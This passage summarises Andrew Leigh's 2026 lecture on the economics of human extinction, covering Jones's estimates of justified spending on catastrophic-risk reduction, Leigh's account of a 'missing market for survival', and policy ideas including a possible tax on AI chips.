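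Andrew Leigh, a serving Australian minister, took the question to economists in a lecture in May 2026. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) gives his text. He argues that economists know how to study recessions and wars, after which societies recover, and have neglected the one loss that ends every later benefit. He cites Jones for the claim that large spending makes sense even if future people count for nothing, and gives the selfish baseline as above 8 percent of GDP. (That is the average of the simulations. The single baseline case is 15.8 percent.)

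Leigh's main contribution is an account of why spending stays low, which he calls the missing market for survival. He points out that countries free-ride, companies profit more from capability than from safety, people not yet born can't vote or pay for their own protection, nobody knows the true risk, and a politician who prevents a disaster has nothing to show for it. If selfish people already have reason to pay, as Jones argues, then the fact that unborn people can't vote or pay isn't the whole explanation. The other causes would keep spending too low even in a country that cared only about its living citizens.

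He asks governments to judge a new technology by its effect on the hazard rate as well as on jobs and growth, to take prevention more seriously, and to keep safety work from falling far behind capability. He doesn't propose a budget. He suggests that Australia become excellent in a narrow field, such as cyber security or biosecurity, within an international network. Jones ends by suggesting a possible tax on the chips that AI companies use, so that those who create the risk pay for research to reduce it.
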